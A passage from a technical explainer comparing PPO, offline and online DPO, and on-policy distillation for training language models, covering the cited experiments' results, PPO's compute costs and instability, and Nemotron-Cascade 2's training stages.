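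This explanation is still a hypothesis. Swamy and colleagues describe it as the one with the least evidence against it, and it depends on how neural networks learn simple functions, which is unsettled. Shi and colleagues' theory gives a related reason why reward models could have an advantage, which is that a reward model can stay accurate when the policy's capacity is limited.

### Reward model, fresh responses or tuning

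The experiments change different things at once. The last row comes from the test of iterative DPO in the previous section:

| Comparison | Separate reward model | Fresh responses | Optimiser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues: PPO and DPO | PPO only | PPO only | Different | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
| Xu and colleagues: iterative and ordinary DPO on dialogue | Iterative only | Iterative only | Same | 0.678 and 0.611 |
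| Xu and colleagues: PPO and iterative DPO on dialogue | Both | Both, but more often in PPO | Different | 0.718 and 0.678 |
| Swamy and colleagues: online and offline DPO | Online only | Online only | Same | Online ahead |
| Lin and colleagues: iterative DPO with explicit or implicit labels | Explicit only | Both | Same | 13.9% and 11.1% |

Tuning can't explain all of the advantage, because online DPO outperformed offline DPO with the same optimiser and settings. Tuning can still determine which method does better in an individual comparison, as the APPS results show.

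The effect of a reward model is harder to separate from the effect of fresh responses, because something has to label those responses. One experiment by Swamy and colleagues comes close to separating them. They used GPT-4o to label a dataset of summaries that all came from the supervised starting model. Offline DPO on these labels did about as well as one round of online DPO in which a reward model labelled new summaries from the same starting model. Using the reward model did bring a benefit when the new summaries came from the improved DPO policy.

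This suggests that much of the gain comes from training on the policy's current outputs. Lin and colleagues' result suggests that label quality matters too. A separate reward model seems valuable mainly because it can score responses that no annotator has seen. However, both tests used small language models, and neither included a reward model with tools, rubrics or merged weights.

### What PPO costs

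DPO's strongest advantage is its simplicity. PPO needs two more models than DPO, a reward model and a value model, and has to generate every response it learns from.

On UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with DPO in about 9 hours. PPO took three days, plus 10 hours to train the reward model, about nine times as long in total on similar TPU hardware. Generation took up more than 95% of PPO's training time.

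Having the policy generate larger batches before each set of updates cut PPO's training time from 60 hours to 12, but lowered the average from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO had reached 61.0 in 9 hours, so the faster version lost nearly all of PPO's advantage. Generating four responses per prompt raised the average to 61.4 but took 32 hours. The slowest version benefits because the current policy generates every response.

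The larger batches at first made PPO training very unstable, because the system calculated probabilities and value predictions for the whole batch before the first update, and these became outdated as the policy changed. Ivison and colleagues fixed this by recalculating them before each smaller update. Making more than one pass over the prompts also sometimes caused training to collapse.

PPO also has no standard recipe. Ivison and colleagues list eight implementation choices, such as whether to normalise rewards and how to initialise the value model, for their own code and four earlier open-source implementations. No two of the five match on all eight. Xu and colleagues found a batch size of 64 too small for programming, but Ivison and colleagues used that size for all their main PPO runs and still beat DPO.

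It is also hard to know when to stop training, because scores on different benchmarks peak at different times. When Ivison and colleagues trained their best PPO policy for three passes over the prompts, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have trained too long. The policy's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, peaked halfway through the first pass, and its GSM8K score peaked at the end of that pass.

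DPO is a reasonable choice when a developer has good preference data that resembles the policy's own responses and little compute for experiments. On HH-RLHF, Ivison and colleagues measured a difference of only 0.1 points between PPO and DPO, which would hardly justify PPO's ninefold training time. The case for PPO is stronger when the target is mathematics or code, or when the policy's responses have moved far from those in the dataset.

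### What developers use

In 2024, Xu and colleagues noted that commercial products such as ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models and PPO, while DPO often led academic benchmarks. Open models trained with DPO included Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct.

In a more recent example, from 2026, NVIDIA chose online training for Nemotron-Cascade 2. After supervised fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues trained the model in seven stages, six using reinforcement learning and one using distillation, with no DPO. The reinforcement learning stages use GRPO with a single update for each batch of responses, so the policy always learns from its current behaviour. They chose this for stability and accuracy, and because it helps keep the policy's responses from becoming too uniform.

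Online training doesn't always involve a preference model, though. In the first stage, which teaches the policy to follow instructions, programs check whether responses meet requirements such as a word limit. Yang and colleagues left out the reward model their earlier system used in this stage, partly to save computation. They could leave it out because later stages restored the conversational quality that this training reduced.

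The distillation stage is an alternative to scoring whole responses. The policy writes a response, and a teacher model provides a separate signal for each token:

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the policy gives it 0.3, the signal is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and training makes that token more likely. Like DPO's implicit reward, the signal is a log ratio of probabilities under two models, but it applies to fresh responses and needs no preference pairs.

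On the difficult prompts of ArenaHard's second version, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RLHF reached 80.7 after 160. On creative writing, the final scores were nearly equal, at 71.0 and 71.2. The step counts exclude the training of the teachers, one of which Yang and colleagues had trained with RLHF from the same starting model. The policy could learn that teacher's preferences quickly because the teacher had already learned them from a reward model, which is a slower process.
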